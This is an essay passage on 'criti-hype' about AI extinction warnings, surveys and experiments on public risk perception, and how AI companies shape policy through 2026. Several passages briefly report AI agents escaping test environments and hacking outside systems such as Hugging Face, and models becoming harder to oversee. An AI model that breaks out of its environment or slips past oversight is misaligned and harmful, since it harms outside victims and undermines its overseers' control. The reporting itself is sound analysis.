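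UMBAU's *Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype* applied the term "criti-hype" to the open letter of March 2023, which called for a pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. More than 27,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk and researchers at Cambridge and Harvard. In UMBAU's view, much of the Western press repeated its claims uncritically. But a nonprofit organized the letter, and a pause would have held back OpenAI, so it seems unlikely that the letter was meant to advertise OpenAI's model.

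Some later writers apply the term "criti-hype" to the companies' own statements. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, defines it as exaggerated self-criticism that promotes a technology's power. This is a more serious accusation than Vinsel's, because Jones suspects the companies of marketing, while a critic in Vinsel's sense can be sincere but mistaken.

Critics made the same accusation in May 2023, when more than 350 researchers and executives, including Sam Altman, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Dylan Baker, an engineer at Timnit Gebru's institute, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm", according to PopSci's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the signatories to a man in a fight shouting "hold me back!" He added that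 most of them meant well, though a sincere warning can still make a product sound powerful.

One reply is that employees see the evidence first, because they work with models that the public can't use yet. Another is that warnings make regulation more likely, which companies usually dislike. Dan Hendrycks, who ran the organization behind the 2023 statement, said many people in the field privately had such worries. Many warnings also come from people with no AI products to sell. Geoffrey Hinton left Google before signing the statement, and Nate Soares, who co-wrote the Harvard study, runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which doesn't sell AI models.

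The point about regulation is the weakest of these. A company's support for regulation is little evidence that it believes its own warnings, because a large company can benefit from rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Jones suspects the AI companies of wanting such rules.

A resignation is more convincing than a company statement, since it costs the employee a job. But large companies have many employees. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 2,000 of them. If its work is fairly safe, each has a 0.1% chance of resigning this year with a public warning, and if it is dangerous, the chance is 1%. The probability that at least one person resigns is then

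1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

if the work is safe, and almost 100% if it is dangerous. The news that somebody has resigned therefore multiplies the odds of danger by only 1/0.86, or about 1.16. The number of resignations would reveal far more, since we would expect about two in the first case and 20 in the second. What the person reports having seen may reveal more still.

### The Coxon resignation and the 10% estimate

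Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Coxon argued that the companies' safety work couldn't withstand the pressure to move fast, and that researchers who saw the dangers carried on because they expected a competitor to go faster if they stopped. He did not call the safety work fake, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

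Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. (Alignment is the attempt to make AI systems reliably do what people intend.) He wrote of the chance that AI would kill everyone, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic was doing its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) reports that Coxon's post had 104 million views within a day and that the Wall Street Journal covered it within hours.

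The story lost some detail as it spread. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that Hubinger considered current risks low, but its headline didn't mention this, and neither did the headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). The CBS headline also left out the ten-year timeframe.

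The worst distortion was the headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*. Coxon had written that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Hubinger had given the 10% estimate for the next ten years. The headline combined the two into a prediction that neither had made, although Chen's article attributed the estimate correctly. The change of date matters because 10% over ten years would mean only about 4% by the end of 2030 if the risk were the same every year, and less if the danger comes mostly from later, more capable systems.

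Defenders and critics drew opposite conclusions. Stanciuc took Hubinger's post as an honest description of a trap in which everyone thinks the risk is real but nobody thinks they can stop alone. Hopkins was struck that nobody at Anthropic had denied what Coxon said.

In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, Bode (2026) complained that Coxon had offered no evidence and had worked at Anthropic for only four months. Bode argued that talk of doomsday helps companies exaggerate what their software can do, makes it easier to pass laws that protect them, and distracts people from corruption and weak regulators. Jones also wanted to know how the extinction would happen and objected that reporters rarely asked, but accepted that there was a serious risk of rogue AI building biological weapons or attacking critical infrastructure.

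After three years at two companies, Coxon could describe how they work and what his colleagues believe, and Hubinger confirmed his account of their beliefs. But neither man's job lets him observe whether superintelligence would kill everyone. Bode's criticism is fair on that point, but he overstated Coxon's position by describing it as a belief that software had become sentient. Coxon had written about companies racing to build self-improving systems, which wouldn't need to be sentient to be dangerous.

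The episode could have made Anthropic's models sound more powerful, but it seems unlikely to have been deliberate advertising, since Coxon accused Anthropic of acting irresponsibly and Hubinger admitted that the company lacked a plan.

The names of the companies probably explain much of the attention. Hubinger's figure lies between the median and the mean of the answers that more than a thousand researchers gave in the 2023 survey, but their question, unlike his estimate, had no ten-year limit, so he expected the danger sooner than many of them did. The difference in 2026 was that a senior employee of a leading company gave the estimate publicly, while agreeing with someone who had just resigned. This drew attention partly because of the company's prestige and partly because people would normally expect its safety researchers to reassure them.

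### The claims about Claude Mythos

Anthropic claimed that Claude Mythos was better than most security experts at finding software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could use. This claim is easier to check than a forecast of extinction, because the software's maintainers can confirm that a reported flaw exists, and outside testers can give a model and human experts the same programs to examine.

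"Better than most experts" could still mean several things. Suppose an expert finds five flaws in a week, and 1,000 copies of a model find 500. Together the copies found 100 times as many flaws as the expert, but on average each found only a tenth as many. If the copies also reported 5,000 flaws that don't exist, someone would have to sort through them. A confirmed list of flaws would show that the model is useful, but not whether it is better than most experts.

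Later events supported the broader warning that AI had become a security problem. When OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, neither company knew at first, according to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). This was an actual break-in with an outside victim, so it is better evidence than a company's description of its own product. However, it involved OpenAI's models rather than Mythos, and some safeguards were off.

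Gebru and Bender treated the Mythos claim as part of the summer's hype. Showing that Anthropic benefited from the claim wouldn't show that people who believed it were wrong, because an accurate warning can also help sell a product. For example, a bank that hears that a model can find flaws in its software has reason both to worry and to buy access.

### What experiments have measured

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the best experiments on warnings about extinction, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They tested the common complaint that such warnings make people care less about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

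Three online experiments in 2024 included 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants were randomly assigned to read five headlines and opening lines about extinction, present harms or AI's benefits, or to a control group that read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not style.

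The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, ratings rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third also used a ten-point scale, where the rise of 0.31 was not significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran.

There was no consistent sign that reading about extinction distracted people from AI's present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after the correction. In the third, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. People in all the groups thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

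This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction quickly displaces people's other worries. Extinction could still draw attention away from other issues in newspapers, which have limited space, and in legislatures, which have limited time. Participants also read only five headlines, while someone following the news in September 2026 might have seen dozens.

None of these experiments varied who gave the warning, but Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) did so for a different risk in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. They showed 2,142 Americans a short text from either a scientist or a journalist about AI's good or bad effects on the environment. People then rated AI's environmental impact from −100 to 100. The control group, which read nothing, averaged 8.5.

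| Message | From a scientist | From a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content shifted people's answers by 20 to 30 points relative to the control group, while changing the messenger made a difference of two points at most. The messenger had a statistically significant effect on only one outcome, how much people preferred a refrigerator with AI, and with so many outcomes tested, that result could be due to chance.

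This suggests that people respond mainly to the content of a warning. But scientists and journalists are both outside the AI industry, and people might react differently to a company, which has a financial interest. They might discount its good news but believe its bad news, or discount both. The experiment also didn't compare famous messengers with unknown ones.

*Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment in China that comes closer to testing how institutional prestige affects beliefs about AI risk. In April 2026, 635 adults each spent 40 seconds looking at an invented social media post about an AI risk, attributed to one of six sources: scientists, the government, an AI company, traditional media, a popular science commentator or an AI system. Zhang measured how credible people found the post, how much they feared AI, and how much they trusted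 AI before and after reading it.

Zhang has released the raw data. With about 106 people per source, a comparison of two sources would reliably detect only a fairly large difference, about 0.4 standard deviations. The messenger's effect in the environmental experiment was far smaller, so finding no difference between companies and scientists would not prove that people treat them alike.

A warning from outside the companies can evidently change minds, at least briefly. Soares gave a talk at Harvard in March 2026 on why he thinks superhuman AI would kill everyone, then discussed it with the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin, who raised objections. Of roughly 180 people in the audience, 89 estimated the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment both before and after. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

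| Familiarity with the topic | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The groups started with similar estimates, and newcomers changed theirs most after the talk. This would be expected if they were hearing the arguments for the first time, though they may also be easier to persuade in general. If the experts' judgment is more reliable, the talk moved newcomers in the wrong direction, but only two experts changed their answers.

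The study had no control group, the audience had chosen to attend, and one of its two authors gave the talk. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just heard a talk about extinction may feel some pressure to give a higher number. Harvard's name on the event may also have influenced their answers, but nobody gave the same talk at a less famous venue for comparison.

Even people who believe AI poses an existential risk may do little about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk had the least potential to mobilize them in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children had the most. A company that wanted to alarm the public would apparently do better to talk about those than about extinction, though this might not matter to a company trying to impress investors.

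### Inferring beliefs from polls and coverage

In *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, Landymore (2026) concluded from a September 2026 Politico poll that most Americans believed AI leaders' warnings that their technology could destroy humanity. But a poll taken after the warnings can't show that the warnings caused the beliefs. In October 2025, almost a year before Coxon resigned, 53% of the 1,770 American adults YouGov polled already thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).

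Other polls give very different figures. In early June 2026, 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought extinction was likely (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In late September, 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*).

The pollsters asked different people different questions, so these figures don't show that fear fell by half and then nearly tripled. "Concerned" is especially ambiguous, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% can reasonably be very concerned about it. Differences in wording like these probably affect the results more than any single news story does.

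Polls that repeat the same question are more useful. Reuters and Ipsos found that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society in September 2026, up from 36% in August. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If the August poll had about as many, the margin of error for the change is nearly four points, so the rise may be due to chance. Quinnipiac found in September that 53% of people expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March.

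In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of people had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight, so lack of awareness can't be the only reason the September warnings didn't change opinion. Most of those people may already have been worried, and a general question about society might miss a change in what people think about extinction.

In Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), the share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose most between 2022 and 2023, from 38% to 52%, and was still 52% in June 2026. ChatGPT came out about two weeks before the 2022 survey. Over the following months, it became widely known and famous researchers signed the public warnings of 2023, so the yearly figures can't separate the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT.

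Political identity also seems to matter. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives stayed about the same, going from 45% to 44%. Both groups had access to the same well-known warnings, so the fame of the source can't explain the difference alone. It might come from how they see the companies, the government or the news outlets that reported the warnings.

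Researchers sometimes make a similar leap from coverage to beliefs. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) cites Neri and Cozman's (2019) argument that experts' public statements increase awareness of existential risk, and that this awareness may come more from those statements than from actual incidents. That is plausible for 2019, when there had been few incidents, but less convincing after the break-ins of 2026.

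Corvinus University of Budapest's *Media hype or scepticism shapes AI's future as much as the technology* (2026) is a press release about the study of three American newspapers by Lilla Vicsek and colleagues. According to the release, the study shows that optimistic or pessimistic coverage strongly influences people's expectations of AI. But Vicsek's team coded articles and did not measure readers' expectations. The study therefore does not show that readers became more optimistic when an article quoted only the company, although the experiments on framing make this fairly plausible.

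### Whom people trust

The frontier labs are well known, but most Americans don't trust their leaders. In a Quinnipiac poll, only 24% of Americans had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 74% had not much or none. In the same poll, 73% were concerned about human survival. These two groups add up to 147%, so at least 47% of people must have been in both. This doesn't fit very well with Landymore's conclusion that people were accepting the leaders' warnings. Some people may worry because they distrust the companies.

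In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) used a national panel of American adults from 2023 to 2025 and found that people viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general. The main reason was doubt about AI scientists' prudence, especially a belief that their work has unintended consequences. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, unfamiliarity with AI is probably not the explanation, because opinions did not improve significantly from 2024 to 2025.

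Distrust of AI scientists may weaken their warnings less than their reassurances, because someone who thinks AI scientists are reckless will not be surprised to hear one call the work dangerous. This is a guess, and testing it would require an experiment that gives people both kinds of message from the same scientist.

Trust in governments is harder to infer from these polls. Many people told Reuters and Ipsos that federal officials should play a major role in setting safety standards, but people can want the government to act because they distrust companies more. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that people who trusted the government to regulate AI supported regulation more, while those who trusted companies to develop it safely supported regulation and slowing down less. These are correlations, and someone who dislikes regulation might come to trust companies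 for that reason.

### When famous sources play down the risk

If trusting companies does make people less worried, a reassuring announcement from a famous lab could lead them to underestimate a danger. In one respect, reassurance could have a stronger effect than a warning, because a finding of "no serious problem" rarely makes the news and few outsiders will check it. A lab's claim that a safety method works deserves the same scrutiny as a claim that its model is frighteningly capable.

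Prestigious journals and newspapers can also play down risk. In June 2023, *Nature* published an editorial telling people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. A week later, a Washington Post article called the existential risk "purely hypothetical", though a small chance of catastrophe can deserve attention even if it is hypothetical. *Big bang, low bar* criticizes both pieces for dismissing the subject. Readers who relied on *Nature*'s reputation would have had a reason to ignore a danger that many AI researchers took seriously. But the journal's prestige was no better as evidence than the prestige of the executives who had signed the extinction statement a few weeks earlier.

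In the year before ChatGPT, the newspapers that Vicsek's team studied made a similar mistake about AI's capability. They seldom mentioned superintelligence or mass job losses, and when they did, they usually presented them as unrealistic or exaggerated. A reader who took this coverage as a forecast would have been badly prepared for the next four years, though the skepticism was a reasonable response to years of broken promises. Jones fears that the same thing could happen again, with people so tired of dramatic warnings that they ignore a correct one.

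## Effects on the policy agenda

Officials can act on a risk that few voters have heard of, or ignore one that most voters fear. Agenda-setting matters because officials have time for only a few issues. It includes how people describe an issue as well as whether officials discuss it. For example, officials who hear that the AI models that broke into Hugging Face "went rogue" may fund research on controlling models, while those who hear that OpenAI ran a careless test may look at the company's legal liability instead.

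An institution's standing could affect the agenda in several ways. Officials hear more about institutions that get more news coverage. A committee chair may prefer witnesses whom colleagues and reporters will recognize. Officials also know less about the newest models than the companies do. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who recognize their own ignorance turn to the dominant technology companies, which have interests of their own. A lab that proposes a way of measuring AI can also influence later discussions, because even people who object to the measure spend time discussing it.

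### What policy experts have noticed

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February of that year. They spoke to a current and a former congressional staffer, five researchers, and people from ten think tanks, advocacy groups and foundations, four of them European. They did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

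Wei and colleagues interviewed experts about regulatory capture, which they define as a policy outcome that results from industry influence and goes against the public interest. They showed the experts a list of ways to influence policy and asked which ones mattered most in AI.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
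| Influence on academics | 10 |
| Control of information | 9 |
| Deference to status | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

One expert described workshops where companies framed the question of which AI harms matter. Others thought voluntary safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, were setting the agenda for regulation. An expert also complained about control of information, saying that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. As for status, some elected officials apparently wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO", while some executives dismissed experts outside the industry as out of date.

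The counts measure how many experts thought a channel was important, not how much it changed policy. The experts chose from a list, and some of them worked for groups that compete with companies for officials' attention. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured US AI policy.

Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared weak rules or none at all. Gebru and Jones suspect instead that AI companies want strict rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, but only three interviews touched on the use of policy against competitors. One expert thought such barriers mattered little when a training run costs a billion dollars. Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

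### Who testifies

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examined six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The first five had 17 witnesses. Eight came from technology companies, five were professors, three represented media companies and their trade associations, and one was a state official. Leach counts two of the professors, Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, as partly from industry. None of the 17 came from a labor union or a consumer group.

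Fame doesn't fully explain who got invited. Five of the eight company witnesses were from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, IBM and Nvidia. The other three ran much less famous firms, Resemble AI, Reality Defender and Deep Media, and spoke at a hearing on election deepfakes, where their work was directly relevant.

Leach argues that senators adopted the industry's way of thinking. At the first hearing, Sam Altman of OpenAI said AI might one day help cure cancer, but that current systems couldn't. At the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" and left out Altman's caveat, much as reporters left out DeepSeek's caveat about its costs.

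But Blumenthal could have heard such claims elsewhere, and another of Leach's examples fits the argument badly. Nvidia's William Dally said at the third hearing that the AI genie was already out of the bottle. Senator Cory Booker had used the same metaphor at the first hearing, so Booker can't have got it from Dally.

Support from prominent scientists also did not convince Blumenthal that a pause in AI development was likely. Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI, had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and both testified at the second hearing, where Blumenthal said he didn't think one was going to happen.

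It is hard to tell whether a company has persuaded a politician or the two already agreed. At a Senate hearing in 2025, Altman suggested that industry could work out the right standards on its own, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Senator Ted Cruz called standards a "code word for regulation", so he probably already agreed with Altman.

### Who sends written evidence

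Anyone can answer a public consultation, so being invited matters less. *Lost in Translation* (2025) examined government consultations on AI in three countries. In Australia, 161 individuals, 106 firms and 65 nonprofits responded. The mix of respondents differed greatly between countries, partly because the governments publicized their requests in different ways.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from US federal agencies. Businesses submitted the most comments, 709. But among comments of the same length, those from universities had 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses, and those from civil society groups had 2.3 times as many. Universities cited research about eight times as often as businesses did.

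Companies' comments contained less technical evidence than one would expect if they were trying to overwhelm regulators with it. Tran and colleagues therefore find little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through comments alone. They suggest that businesses rely more on status and experience. That would fit the view that reputation matters, since a company that regulators already know may feel less need to support its claims. Another possible explanation is that a company describing its own product has no paper to cite.

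About 42% of the research citations were to preprints, and this share did not differ reliably between types of commenter. Regulators therefore often see AI research before peer review, which may give them more reason to rely on the author's name.

Tran and colleagues left out 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, about 80% of them from individuals. Leaving these out makes sense in a study of evidence, but it makes the public's share of the comments look smaller than it was.

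The paper could not measure whether the comments changed any rules, but it cites research by Alexander Love on 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In about two thirds of cases where an agency cited a comment, the binding text of the rule didn't change. Agencies often cited comments that they rejected, particularly those from groups with a lot of resources.

### Which research officials cite

Citations in policy documents are a more direct sign of which research reaches officials, but they miss a lot. According to *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026), they measure attention from policymakers, "or at least from authors of policy documents". If an official reads a company's blog post and then changes a regulation, the citation data may not show it.

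Asatani, Iwata and colleagues (2025), in *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy*, examined 230,737 papers that intergovernmental organizations, such as the United Nations and the World Bank, cited between 2015 and 2023. These organizations cited only 0.71% of papers published since 2015. But a paper had a more than 10% chance of being cited if any of its authors had eight or more earlier papers cited by these organizations.

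Asatani and colleagues call this a Matthew effect, though influential authors may also choose topics that the organizations need to know about. To control for topic, Asatani and colleagues paired papers on very similar topics in climate modeling. The organizations cited 50% of the papers by the most influential authors and 28% of the others. The paired papers may still have differed in quality, and the researchers did not repeat the comparison for AI.

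Influence was much less concentrated in AI than in climate modeling. In climate modeling, 0.62% of the cited authors accounted for 30% of the cited work, so on average each had about 48 times the influence of a typical cited author. In data science and AI, 3.5% of the cited authors accounted for the same share, so each had about nine times the typical influence. This counts against the idea that a few famous researchers supply most of the AI research that international organizations use, at least up to 2023. AI is a young subject in policy, and influence within it may become more concentrated.

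Politics also affects which research officials use. Tran and colleagues cite a study of US congressional committees and think tanks in which only 5% of the papers cited by either party's side were cited by both.

Nobody appears to have counted how often policy documents cite frontier labs compared with universities. The closest evidence is Bak-Coleman and colleagues' work on social media research, which found that authors with industry ties also had an advantage in policy documents.

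*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability research than the leading universities did. Most of the research on testing concerned models before their release. Officials who rely on the most-cited work may therefore learn more about laboratory tests than about what happens when millions of people use a model.

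### Two agreements in the fall of 2026

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed an accord on AI safety at the White House. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

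Basu's summary suggests that the companies got terms they could easily accept, though the government wanted deadlines for some commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. The White House was also considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

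TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* reported that the executives at the meeting included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. No university, civil society group or foreign developer signed. Economic power explains the list of signatories at least as well as scientific prestige does. Nvidia is on the list mainly because the others need its chips, and it would probably have been included even if it had never published a paper.

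The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French president Emmanuel Macron promoted, had a broader group of signatories. The Next Web reported that six countries and ten companies signed it on 9 November, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", which is open to interpretation. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

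The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Google and Meta had accepted the White House accord six weeks earlier, so they weren't opposed to every public commitment. The United States and China lead AI development, so an agreement without them can't set rules for most of the leading models, even if it has a few prestigious signatories.

Besides reputation, another likely reason that AI reached both agendas is that AI agents had broken into other companies' systems in the preceding months. Governments might have responded to these break-ins regardless of who had built the agents.

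### OpenAI proposes a yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that labs use perplexity as a shared measure for limiting AI (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development*). Sam Altman and Greg Brockman followed on 30 November with the OpenAI essay *People must remain in control of the future*, which argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wanted labs to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each step up in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

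Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next fragment of a word. If p is the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next, then

loss = average of −ln p,  perplexity = e^loss

and lower values mean better predictions. OpenAI measures this on its own internal code, which it keeps out of the training data. Its loss was about 0.99 at the time of GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began to solve open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). In terms of perplexity, the model went from being as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely fragments to someone choosing among 2.1.

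Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December with two main objections. One was that each lab tests its models on its own code, so the labs' numbers aren't comparable. As an invented example, suppose a model has a loss of 0.2 on routine code and 1.0 on original code. Its loss would be 0.6 at a lab where half the code is routine and 0.8 at a lab where only a quarter is. That difference is almost as large as the improvement in OpenAI's models between GPT-3.5 and the point when they solved open problems.

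The other objection was that perplexity measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Labs then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. A limit on perplexity could therefore lead labs to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thought might be more dangerous.

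OpenAI largely set the terms of this discussion. Anthropic objected to the measure but still published its own loss figures. OpenAI's essays did not name a government body or outside verifier to check the numbers, though Kaplan raised the idea of placing outside evaluators inside the labs. The former congressional staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed had warned that companies prefer to argue over technical details, which they know better than anyone else.

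OpenAI's name was only part of the reason the proposal drew attention. A professor could have suggested perplexity as a limit but could not have shown how it related to the abilities of OpenAI's models, because OpenAI had kept its record of that relationship private since at least 2019. The proposal was for an agreement among labs, and it is too early to know whether governments will take it up.

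### The case for listening to the companies

The largest developers are the main subject of AI policy. Companies now build nearly all notable models, by Stanford HAI's count, so officials who want to regulate the most capable ones have to deal with those companies. If senators want to know how OpenAI tests its models, someone from OpenAI is an obvious witness. Wei and colleagues accept that some industry involvement is desirable because it gives regulators technical knowledge they would otherwise lack.

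Some of the evidence also exists only inside the companies. Outsiders can test a released model, but they can't see what went wrong in a private test unless the company tells them or the model attacks computers outside the company.

Officials who depend on companies for information can still act against them. The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, according to Reuters, citing Bloomberg. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Since August, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company's prominence may also attract regulatory scrutiny. DeepSeek's sudden fame led some governments to ban its chatbot.

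Public testing bodies make officials less dependent on what companies tell them. For example, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models were becoming harder to oversee, partly because they increasingly solve difficult problems without visible reasoning. But the institute still needs companies' cooperation to test models that the public can't use.

Governments can also ask a large group of experts to summarize the evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has an advisory panel of experts nominated by governments. Its outside reviewers came from 18 companies and about 30 civil society organizations, including little-known groups as well as the frontier labs. A list of reviewers doesn't show whose comments changed the text, though.

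The Leiden Declaration advises policymakers to consult specialists, not only press releases. This is good advice when specialists can check a claim themselves, as Thomas Bloom did with OpenAI's results on Erdős problems. It helps less when a company says its unreleased model is safe, because an outside expert may have nothing to examine.

Officials may also struggle to find experts with no ties to AI companies. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that a 2024 proposal for science-based AI policy didn't disclose that five of its 17 authors had connections to for-profit companies. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had cofounded technology companies. The proposal's advice may still have been good, but an official who knew about these connections might have read it differently.

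### Reputation, money and size

Most prestigious companies also have money, lobbyists and many customers, so it is hard to tell whether prestige or one of these other advantages gets an official's attention. Industry hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. That year, 77% of the meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission registered were with industry. A lobbyist can get a meeting for a company the official has never heard of. One expert told Wei and colleagues that elected officials more or less have to meet lobbyists, because refusing looks like a snub.

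Some influence that seems to come from prestige may come from personal connections. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, left to work for Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. Its fame and size might explain one seat, but not why it got two when other famous companies got one.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) maps the ways large AI companies influence the law. One of the most common was to spread the idea that regulation stifles innovation, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. Others included lobbying, contentious interpretations of existing laws, and retaliation against whistleblowers and researchers. Little of this requires scientific prestige. A little-known trade association can argue against regulation,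 and a company with good lawyers can stretch the meaning of a copyright law whatever its reputation among researchers.

A company's market size also affects how much legislators listen to it, separately from its prestige. A new rule for OpenAI would affect hundreds of millions of users. Legislators would probably listen to an electricity company with that many customers even if its research were mediocre.

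The French company Mistral had political connections before it had much of a reputation. One of its founders, Cédric O, was a former senior French official. Two of the experts independently told Wei and colleagues that he lobbied for a provision in the European Union's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from some requirements. At the Senate hearing, by contrast, Bengio and Russell had great scientific prestige but no large company's lobbying operation behind their call for a pause. Their reputations probably helped to get them invited, but the subcommittee's chairman still dismissed the idea.
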